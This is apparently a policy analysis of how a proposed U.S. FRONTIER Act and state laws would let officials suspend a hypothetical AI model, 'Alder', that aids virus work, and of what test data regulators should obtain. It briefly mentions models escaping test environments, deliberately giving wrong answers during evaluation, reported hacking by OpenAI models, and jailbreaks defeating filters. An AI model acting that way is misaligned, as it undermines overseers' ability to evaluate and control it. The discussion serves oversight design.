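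Both laws also limit what kind of help counts. California requires "expert-level assistance", while the federal FRONTIER Act requires assistance that is "not publicly available", so a modest but unpublished hint could meet the federal test and fail California's. Alder outscored working virologists, so its help looks expert-level. But both laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form", so the finding could still fail if textbooks contain similar information.

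However, a model can help people in ways beyond giving them facts. Every sentence Alder writes might appear in some textbook, but a novice with 200 textbooks wouldn't know which sentence explained their failed experiment. The exclusion covers "information", so the Secretary could argue that picking out the right fact is a separate form of assistance. A score on 100 questions wouldn't be enough to prove this, so Commerce would need to compare people using Alder with people using a library and a search engine.

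### Small chances of large disasters

The 50-person threshold produces some odd results. If Alder would almost certainly lead to one attack a year with 40 deaths, section 8 would not apply, because the attack falls below the threshold. If Alder instead creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 20,000 people, the risk may count as catastrophic, even though the expected toll is two deaths a year, a twentieth of the first figure.

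There is a decent argument for treating them differently. Police, hospitals and ordinary laws can cope with 40 deaths much better than with 20,000, and Congress may want an emergency power only for disasters that overwhelm them. But whether the epidemic counts at all depends on the meaning of "material", which the bill doesn't define.

Alder's developer would say that "material" sets a minimum probability, since the figure of 50 people already covers severity, and that 1 in 10,000 is too small to meet it. It could add that the drafters of the U.S. House of Representatives bill apparently knew how to ask for both to be weighed, since the bill refers to "probability and magnitude" when it defines acceptable levels of risk mitigation, but not when it defines catastrophic risk.

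The Secretary would cite the Ethyl case. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl argued that harm therefore had to be probable. The D.C. Circuit disagreed by five votes to four. It held that danger combines probability and severity, so people can be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm", and it described the necessary risk as inversely proportional to the harm.

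Taken literally, that formula favors the government. If a 1 in 100 chance of 51 deaths is material, then so is a 1 in 39,000 chance of 20,000 deaths, because both come to roughly half an expected death. The epidemic would easily meet that standard. The Secretary's reading seems better, since it would be strange for "material" to require the same probability for 51 deaths as for 20,000.

But the formula needs a lower limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, so an official could justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. The word "foreseeable" might prevent this if courts read it as requiring the Secretary to describe a believable series of steps from the model to the deaths.

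The bill also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the risk. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 over a decade, but about 1 in 81,000 over the 45 days of a provisional order. The Secretary would naturally cite the ten-year figure, and the developer would cite the 45-day one. Commerce could avoid much of this argument by publishing the period it will use before any case arises.

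### When a danger is imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk has to be close, but the definition doesn't explicitly require the deaths to happen soon. This matters for biological weapons because someone who gets help from Alder today might need a year to grow and release a virus.

American courts have already drawn this distinction in hazardous waste law, which allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In the leading case, *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), KFC Western had spent $211,000 removing oily soil from its land, and three years later sued the former owners for the money under this law. It lost because the soil was no longer dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the threat must be "present now", although its impact "may not be felt until later".

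In *Maine Peoples v. Holtrachem* (2006), the First Circuit required only a "reasonable prospect" of a serious, near-term threat. A threat can be near-term even if the harm comes much later. The opinion gives the example of a carcinogen released today that may cause cancer in twenty years.

Dangerous advice is like the carcinogen in that Alder's developer can't take it back once a user has read it. On this reading, the Secretary could call the risk imminent without predicting an attack within weeks. But the waste law covers waste that "may present" a danger, while the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to find that a model's development, deployment or internal use "presents" one. A court could reasonably take the missing "may" to mean that Congress wanted a firmer finding.

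Under the slightly different test in the Consumer Product Safety Act, the product safety commission can go to court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death or severe injury. The word "unreasonable" lets a judge consider how useful the product is. Section 8 doesn't include that word, so Alder's value to vaccine researchers would not directly affect whether the risk was imminent.

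Workplace law may offer the most practical test. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary can ask a judge to stop dangerous work if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. How long ordinary enforcement takes therefore helps determine whether a danger counts as imminent.

The FRONTIER Act also has a slower process, at least for the largest developers. If an IVO finds that its earlier approval of a developer's precautions no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to describe its repairs, and the IVO has seven more to judge them. The Under Secretary should have everything within 28 days of the IVO's finding. An emergency order is hard to justify if this process is likely to fix Alder before anyone can exploit it, but 28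 days is probably too long if the jailbreak is already on a public forum.

The older cases also involved much gentler remedies. In the Ethyl case, the EPA reduced the lead in petrol over five years. The judges relied on an earlier case about Reserve Mining, a company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The theory that swallowing the waste caused cancer was "acceptable but unproved". That was enough for the court to call the waste a danger, but because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company "a reasonable time" to stop. These cases are good authority for acting on a small risk of a terrible harm, but much weaker authority for shutting a product down immediately. A Secretary who relied on them would do well to consider a partial order first.

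### Ability, access and intent

The danger Alder poses depends on both its ability and how likely that ability is to cause harm. Waste in a sealed drum may be just as poisonous as waste in a reservoir, but far fewer people are likely to drink it. Besides the ability itself, the Secretary needs to show how it could reach somebody who would misuse it, or how the model could cause harm by itself.

When anyone can use the public jailbreak, evidence of ability may be enough. The Secretary wouldn't have to name a terrorist, just as a water regulator doesn't have to name the people who will get cancer. But the other steps still matter. If growing the virus requires a sample that only two guarded laboratories have, even perfect advice from Alder might not create a material risk.

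If Alder's filters work, the same ability is much weaker evidence of an imminent risk. The Secretary would then need further evidence, such as signs that attackers were close to a bypass, or an account whose questions followed the steps of making a weapon. Evidence about intent is particularly valuable because it can justify a narrow response, such as blocking one customer, which may remove the danger without affecting anyone else.

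A plan to publish Alder's weights would make evidence of intent less important. Since nobody could undo the release, Alder's abilities and a release date might be enough to make the risk "impending". If only a few employees can use Alder, the Secretary would need evidence about those employees, thieves or the model's own behaviour.

The bill has a gap in how it covers theft. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "storage" of a model, so badly guarded weights can qualify. But section 8 lets the Secretary act only if development, deployment or internal use presents the risk. Suppose Alder's developer has stopped using the model and left the weights on a poorly protected server. The Secretary could have good evidence of a catastrophic risk but no development, deployment or internal use to suspend.

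A government that fears a model will act by itself doesn't need to show human intent. The most useful evidence would be of what the model tends to do, such as repeated attempts to escape its test environment when nobody has asked it to. A test showing that a model can break into a computer doesn't show that it will do so without an instruction.

Past misuse isn't enough either if the danger has gone. By the reasoning in the restaurant case, a jailbreak that the developer has fully repaired can't support a new order, even if criminals used it last month. The jailbreak might show that the filters are generally weak, but the Secretary would have to support that argument with evidence from the current version.

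### Dangerous compared with what

Anthropic's best argument in June was that weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report. If a rival offers the same ability, removing one model inconveniences its customers without making anyone safer. It therefore seems natural to measure how much risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose.

Suppose a terrorist group has a 2% chance of success using textbooks, and a 5% chance using either Alder or a rival model. Alder adds three percentage points compared with the textbooks and nothing compared with the rival. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that suspending its model alone would achieve nothing. If Commerce accepts both arguments, the group keeps its 5% chance, although suspending both models would reduce it to 2%.

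The same problem can build up over time. If each of ten successive models raises the group's chance by half a percentage point, that chance goes from 2% to 7%, yet no single release looks like a material change. Each developer can argue that its model adds little beyond the previous one, and the first developer can make the same argument about textbooks.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this. Its exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broad, general-purpose AI model, so Alder's developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same words. California's legislators added them to SB 53 during its passage, along with other exemptions, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

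This protection has two weaknesses. First, the main clause on weapons refers to assistance that is "not publicly available" without repeating the words about foundation models, so a developer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes the help publicly available. But on that reading, Alder's own release would make its help publicly available too, so a court would probably reject the argument. The second weakness is harder to fix. If users post a chatbot's answers on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so dangerous answers could become part of the public baseline because an earlier model had leaked them. Congress could prevent this by requiring every model to be compared with what was public on a fixed date.

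A fixed baseline would help the Secretary decide whether Alder is dangerous, but the choice of what to do about it still depends on rival models. In the Clean Air Act, Congress required the EPA to find, before banning a fuel additive, that its likely replacement wouldn't endanger the public as much or more. Section 8 requires no such finding, even though suspending Alder could increase the risk if its users moved to a model with weaker filters. The Secretary should check for this anyway, and if several models are equally dangerous, issue orders against all of their developers on the same day. If one of those models is foreign and people can already download it, suspending Alder may achieve little.

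### Why the laws begin with computing power

Nobody could run all these comparisons on every AI model, so the laws first filter models by training compute. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does fairly well on all three, and an inspector can check it against records of the chips used and how long they ran. A virology score isn't available until the model exists, and it depends on who runs the test.

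The first version of New York's RAISE Act required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A disadvantage of a cost test is that the same training run can fall outside the law when chips get cheaper.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the filter can catch a huge, harmless model or miss a small, dangerous one. The harmless model's developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork, but the Secretary still can't suspend the model without finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The dangerous model, however, escapes section 8 completely. Rowan, the other invented virology model, took less than a tenth of the bill's threshold to train, so its 58 correct answers would be irrelevant. The Secretary would lack the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

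Small models could become capable as better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the amount halved every year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, a quarter of the threshold. A developer could also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the bill's formula doesn't clearly count the computing that went into the large one. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

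The FRONTIER Act handles improvements in algorithms and hardware badly. It requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider those improvements. They make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise it.

Even a lower threshold would miss some systems, because a frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and designed it for general use. If a laboratory trained a specialised system on viral genomes and the system only designed viruses, the bill would not cover it, however much computing the laboratory used.

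## Obtaining the test data

An agency can apply these definitions to Alder only if it knows what the model can do, and the developer initially holds nearly all the evidence. Depending on the law and the developer's willingness to share, officials might get anything from one sentence on a website to the model's weights. More access lets officials check more of the developer's claims, but they also need more staff and end up holding material that criminals would want to steal.

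### Six levels of access

A public summary gives an agency the least information. Suppose Alder's developer announces that the model offers "no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond public sources". Nobody could tell from this sentence that Alder had outscored working virologists by 20 points. Still, any official can read it without a security clearance and compare it with the company's claims about earlier models, and the company may choose its words more carefully if the law punishes false statements.

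A confidential report can include details the developer has good reason not to publish, such as the steps in growing the virus that Alder explained best. It might also give Alder's score of 60, the virologists' score of 40 and the elicitation method, so officials could spot a weak test or a missing comparison. However, the developer still decides which tests to describe, and the agency needs a secure place to keep the report and someone qualified to read it.

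With raw test results, officials can regrade the answers themselves, much as American drug regulators reanalyse companies' trial data. They could find out whether Alder's 40 failures were mistakes or refusals. But if the developer ran each question ten times, a virologist who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 transcripts would need about four working weeks. The file would also be dangerous, because about 600 of the transcripts would contain correct advice on growing a virus. If the questions leaked, developers could train future models on them, and the test would lose much of its value.

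Even raw results cover only the tests the developer ran. If nobody asked Alder how to spread a virus through the air, no transcript will show whether it can help. An agency that tests the model through an interface can ask its own questions. An official could open an ordinary account, though the developer might block a customer who kept asking about viruses. Such testing measures what the public can get from Alder, which was 3 answers out of 100. The agency needs good questions, experts to grade the answers and some proof that it is testing the version on sale. The developer may also be able to read the agency's questions in its logs.

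To learn what an attacker would get from a successful jailbreak, testers need a version of Alder with its filters off, and preferably one that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. They would get the score of 60 by testing this version. Anyone who stole a tester's password could use the dangerous version too, so the agency needs vetted staff and much tighter security than for ordinary testing.

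The greatest access includes the weights, the developer's staff and its internal records. With the weights, testers can train Alder further on virology papers, which shows what a determined group could do with stolen or published weights. But an agency that holds the weights becomes another target for thieves, and few agencies own the hardware to run a frontier model. Testing on the developer's machines avoids both problems, although the testers then depend on the developer to run those machines honestly.

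Interviews and records are much easier to obtain than weights, and they can reveal things that no test would. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball summarises a New York Times investigation based on OpenAI's internal emails. Months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, staff had raised concerns about the models' security, which the company ignored. Executives had also called for faster testing, which then lacked proper security checks. An agency with only one day to spend on Alder might learn more by interviewing the person who ran the virology test than by examining the weights.

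### What the states and the EU receive

California's SB 53 gives officials mostly summaries. The largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These reports are useful because an internal model has no customers who might notice a problem. However, SB 53 gives the office no express right to demand the full assessments or the underlying test results.

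New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" statutes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. The U.S. House of Representatives text would bar states from requiring that outside evaluators get access to weights, source code or evaluation results. State attorneys general could instead sign up to receive some of the federal reports.

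The EU gets much more detail. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice requires developers that have signed the code to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release the model. The report covers the evaluation results, how the developer graded the evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

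Five samples would probably expose a completely worthless test, but they could easily miss an occasional problem. If Alder deliberately gave wrong answers in 5% of attempts, five random transcripts would include at least one such answer only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). The AI Office would need 59 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. It also has to trust the developer to choose the samples at random. As a simple precaution, it could ask for a numbered list of all attempts and let officials choose which transcripts to see.

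The code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its refusal matters less than it would in a purely voluntary system, because the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and evaluate models whether or not their developers have signed.

### Testing by agreement

In the United States and Britain, government testers have more access to the models than state officials do, but only because developers allow it. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's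 priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

The public sees little of this work. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That may be why the public learned of CAISI's best-known finding about Fable's filters from Anthropic.

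The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second voluntary route. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days, which could mean a single day, before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, so Alder's developer might never have a reason to submit it. CAISI's agreements look like the better route for a biological danger.

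The order also allows conditions on access, including limits on confidentiality and "use". A developer could try to negotiate terms that let the government test a model but not use the results to restrict it. An agency that accepted such terms could know that Alder was dangerous and still need other evidence to order restrictions on it. Outsiders can't check whether any company has obtained such terms, because the White House has kept the details of the scheme private.

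On August 4, companies reviewed a draft of the White House's AI testing framework in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that there were no plans to publish it, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only the participating companies would get the details. The administration finalised the framework that month but had not released it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

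Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers who knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to fail them. But that doesn't justify hiding which companies take part or the testers' general criteria, both of which the Cato Institute (2026) expected to stay secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would add a step before each release, but it seems a reasonable way to catch errors without publishing the tests.

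Developers have mostly cooperated so far. OpenAI worked with the government before GPT-5.6 came out in July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model, as Forlini reported. Meta was slower. In *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Hale (2026) described the White House urging it to submit its models on June 24, after OpenAI, Google and others had done so. By August Meta was at the meeting on the framework. These companies had just seen the June order against Anthropic, so it is hard to know how much of their cooperation was voluntary.

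In September, Meta and five other companies also signed a White House accord that promised outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. An audit that only the board reads may improve a company's behaviour, but it would not help Commerce decide whether to suspend Alder.

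The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, and its access is less secure because most of the leading developers are American. When it apparently lost access to Anthropic's models under the June order, Britain couldn't compel the company or the US government to restore it.

| Arrangement | Greatest access officials get | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A confidential summary of internal-use risks | No |
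| EU Code of Practice | A confidential report with sample transcripts | Yes, but the Commission can still use its powers under the AI Act |
| CAISI agreements | The agency's own tests, sometimes with safeguards removed | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2 | Early access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | The agency's own tests, including attacks on safeguards | Yes |

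Outside the EU, officials can compel developers to send documents but need their permission to test models. A developer with something to hide would presumably send a vague summary and decline the tests.

### What Commerce would see under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap, mainly for the largest companies. Its duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Only the handful of "very large" developers need an IVO.

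| Document | Who must provide it | How often | What Commerce receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model, with the results of risk assessments | Every frontier developer | At each release or major change | The public report, and an unredacted copy if the developer removed anything |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large developers | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule | The summary |
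| Audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Large developers | Every year | A redacted report, though the bill is inconsistent |
| IVO assessment | Very large developers | At least every six months | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
| Material supporting the IVO's assessment | Very large developers and their IVOs | On request | Unredacted access |

The internal-use summaries resemble California's, except that the developer needs Commerce's agreement to change the schedule. They also have the same weakness. If Alder's developer reports that internal risks are "low", the clause does not entitle Commerce to the assessment behind that rating.

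Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill is unclear about whether Commerce would receive the full yearly audit reports, though Congress could settle this by adding a sentence. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, and another grants access to a redacted version on request. But a general clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted, which includes the audit report. Commerce would argue that the general clause entitles it to the full report, while a developer would reply that Congress wouldn't have granted access to a redacted report if officials already had the full one. The developer's reading fits the specific clauses better, but it leads to the odd result that Commerce could read the secrets in a routine product report but not those in an audit.

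The missing passages may matter less than they seem to, because the auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework. A developer could follow a poor framework perfectly and get an excellent report. The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and an auditor can't regrade 1,000 transcripts from memory.

IVOs get better terms, as they can ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. Any security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any important limits the developer places on access. The developer receives the report at the same time as Commerce, so the developer can't soften the findings before officials see them.

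### Whether Commerce could investigate

Critics say the bill gives the agency no power to investigate and leaves it to rely on the reports it receives, and for most developers they are largely right. The bill does not authorise it to issue subpoenas, inspect offices or test models. If a company with $40 million in revenue trained a frontier model, Commerce would get its public report and any incident reports. The Under Secretary could require more detail in incident reports by regulation, but that would help only after an incident. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go much further, since developers could be required to hand over code and weights under its testing programme.

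The criticism is too strong when applied to the very large developers. Commerce can request the unredacted material behind an IVO's assessment and can order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings or to follow up a major change in risk. If the IVO had tested Alder's new jailbreak, Commerce could ask for all 50 useful answers on the day the referral arrived.

However, Commerce's access depends on how thorough the IVO was. If the IVO read only the developer's summary, its supporting materials might not include transcripts. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments by rule, so the Under Secretary could require every IVO to obtain raw results for the most dangerous abilities. Commerce could then access those results.

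A very large developer that denies information to its IVO faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't include the duty to give Commerce the supporting materials in its list of duties that carry this fine. This may be a numbering mistake, because the list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which gives developers nothing to violate. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply, but that would take time that Commerce might not have in an emergency. The clause also sets no deadline for answering a request.

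A developer whose model is offline has a strong reason to send data quickly, so a Secretary who couldn't get the transcripts might be tempted to issue a provisional order partly to obtain them. A penalty for refusing the request and a deadline of perhaps three days would give Commerce a milder way to get them.

### The developers' case against sharing

Developers have good reasons to be careful with this material. Alder's transcripts might show how the model reasons, and a rival could train a competing model on enough of them. The test settings might reveal methods that took years to develop. Material held by the agency could leak when officials leave to join a competitor or when hackers break into government systems. A leak of the virology answers could also cause the harm that the agency was trying to prevent.

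Secure rooms and on-site review prevent leaks fairly well. Officials read the transcripts on a computer with no internet connection, either at the agency or at the developer's office, and take nothing away. But an agency that keeps no copy may have nothing to show a judge six months later. The developer could keep a sealed copy and produce it if the case goes to court. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers and IVOs to keep the material behind an assessment for at least five years.

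An agency can also check a large set of results without taking a copy of all of it. With 1,000 transcripts, for example, its experts could read 59 on site and confirm that an automatic grader agrees with them, then run the grader on the other 941 on the developer's machines. This would save about four weeks of reading, and it would protect the virology answers because the experts would leave with only the scores and a few notes. Officials would still have to make sure that nobody had edited the files beforehand.

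Confidential annexes are a better way to handle details that are too sensitive to publish. The main report could disclose that Alder outscored working virologists, and the annex could explain which steps it helped with. The FRONTIER Act allows this for IVO assessments, provided that the public version describes what is missing and why. If an official thinks a developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days of a request.

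The bill exempts IVO assessments and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, but not the quarterly internal-use summaries or the yearly audits. The Act's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover much of their contents. Still, California expressly exempts its internal-use summaries from its public records law, and Congress could easily do the same.

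Wide sharing could also discourage testing, a problem that better security doesn't solve. If every alarming transcript goes to an agency that can suspend the product, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests or to stop before the results get worse. The agency therefore has to specify a minimum set of tests and run some of its own, so that a developer can't avoid suspension by testing less.

Despite these objections, an agency deciding whether to take a model away from millions of users should get more than a summary of the test data. The objections are better reasons to limit how many people see the data and how much of it is taken off-site. They are strongest against copying the weights, which the agency often won't need.

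### What to request first

Suppose Commerce learns of Alder's new jailbreak and has a few days to decide what to do. It should start with evidence that is cheap to provide or easy to lose, roughly in this order:

1. A promise to preserve everything. The developer should stop deleting logs and keep a copy of the exact version on sale, because it may replace both within days.
2. A list of every virology test it has run on Alder, with dates, versions, settings and the safeguards in place, including runs that failed or that somebody stopped early. The list contains no dangerous advice, and it shows officials what else to ask for.
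3. The transcripts and grades from the tests closest to the suspected danger, along with the virologists' results on the same questions. Officials should choose the sample themselves if they can't read all of it.
4. Access to Alder with its safeguards on and off, so that testers can try the jailbreak and compare its answers with the model's full ability.
5. Records of attempts to misuse Alder in the same way, such as accounts that the developer has blocked. These bear on how close the danger is, which no virology score can show.
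6. An interview with the people who ran the tests, and any internal messages in which staff disagreed about the results.
7. The weights, but only for testing on the developer's premises, and only if officials need to know what further training could add. They would need to know this if the developer were about to publish them.

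## Deciding whether a summary is enough: drugs, chemicals, aircraft and cars

Commerce could ask for all of Alder's raw test results, but its experts might need weeks to read them, and a provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Whether they should read them depends on how often a company's summary leaves out or obscures something that would change the decision. AI regulation is too new to offer much evidence on this, but drug, chemical, aircraft and car regulators have decades of experience, including several disasters.

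A company's summary can mislead in four ways. The company can leave out unfavourable tests (selection), calculate or classify results in a flattering way (analysis), describe accurate figures misleadingly (wording), or invent results (fabrication). Raw data is good for exposing some of these but not others. For example, complete records of nine successful tests won't show an agency that the company ran a tenth.

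Most of the known cases became famous because something went badly wrong, so they are better evidence of how summaries fail than of how often they do. The main exception is the research on antidepressants, which started from the regulator's files rather than a scandal.

### Results that companies left out

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to rely on, and state in advance how it will measure success. It must later report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's analysis. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and looked for the matching journal articles.

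The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials it had judged negative or questionable, journals published three as unsuccessful and 11 as if they had succeeded, and never published the other 22. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

In each of the 11 flattering articles, the drug had failed on the measure the company had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different result that looked better. Nine left out the chosen measure.

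Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the drugs seemed to help, measured as the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The trials that reached a journal averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 from how articles reported the published ones.

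Nobody could have learned about the missing trials from the patient records of the published ones. The FDA avoided the larger error because it had a list of the trials and a written plan for each, both much shorter than the raw data. The researchers worked from the FDA's written reviews and didn't need patient files. They couldn't tell whether companies had held articles back or editors had rejected them.

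The problem has since become smaller. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found an inflation of 0.05, down from 0.10. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. New rules from 2005 onward on registering trials and reporting their results probably helped, though four drugs are a small sample. For one of the four, vilazodone, journals still published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

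Reporting bias goes well beyond psychiatry. *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments. One of the most expensive disputes was over Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled in huge quantities. An influential 2003 article pooled ten of the manufacturer's trials, most of them unpublished, and concluded that the drug prevented serious complications. Outside researchers could not check this conclusion.

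Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, reviewed Tamiflu and a related drug for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Instead of journal articles, they used clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours. The reviewers also found that Tamiflu made vomiting more common, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

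The full reports didn't end the argument. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that both sides agree that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but disagree about how it works. Researchers had no randomised trials they could pool to measure its effect on severe illness, though observational studies suggest that it prevents deaths among very sick patients. The full reports corrected the main fault in the original evidence, which was selection. But they couldn't settle the drug's effect on severe illness, which governments most wanted to know, because the trials were too small to measure it.

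Chemical companies in the EU also leave gaps in what they submit, but often because nobody ran the tests. A company registering a chemical under the REACH regulation sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a "robust study summary" of each important study. Under the regulation, the summary should be detailed enough for an independent assessment, so that officials seldom need the full report. The company must have the right to use the full report but doesn't normally submit it.

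The law at first required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers, and the European Commission raised this to 20% in 2020. In 2018 ECHA had to ask for more information in about three-quarters of its checks, though it tends to pick dossiers that already look weak. It compared the dossiers with the list of data that the law requires, rather than with laboratory records. In a typical failure, a company had skipped a test and argued, without enough support, that results for a similar chemical would do. A careful official could see this in the dossier itself. The checks are therefore very weak evidence of whether the summaries of completed studies were accurate.

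### Accurate figures with a misleading description

Study 329 provides the best-documented comparison of a company's account of a trial with the evidence behind it. The drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), gave 275 depressed adolescents either paroxetine (sold as Paxil), an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) later reanalysed the trial using its original plan, the company's study report and some of the patients' records.

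The reanalysis and the company's own study report gave the same numbers for how well the drug worked. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The plan had treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter, and the actual difference of 1.6 could easily have been due to chance. The 2001 article reached a more favorable conclusion by relying on four measures that weren't in the plan. According to the company's report, staff had added them before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document proving this and never got one.

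The faults here were in selection and wording, so anyone with the plan and the study report could have found them without opening any patient's file. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a ghostwriter had drafted the article from a summary of the study report, so its readers were two steps away from the evidence.

The side effects were harder to untangle. These are the numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, depending on who was counting:

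| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the increase comes from including the weeks in which patients were coming off the drug. Much of the rest comes from how side effects were labelled. The company had mostly recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. The article also listed only side effects that more than 5% of patients had experienced, a rule that can hide a common problem. If 12% of patients became agitated, and staff split them evenly between "agitation", "anxiety" and "nervousness", each label would cover 4% and the article would list none of them.

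GSK let the team see about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress. The team could view them only through a remote desktop, one page at a time, and could not print them. One researcher did most of the work and needed about 1,000 hours to review the forms of 93 patients. Those forms contained 23 side effects of paroxetine that were missing from the company's list, more than half of them psychiatric.

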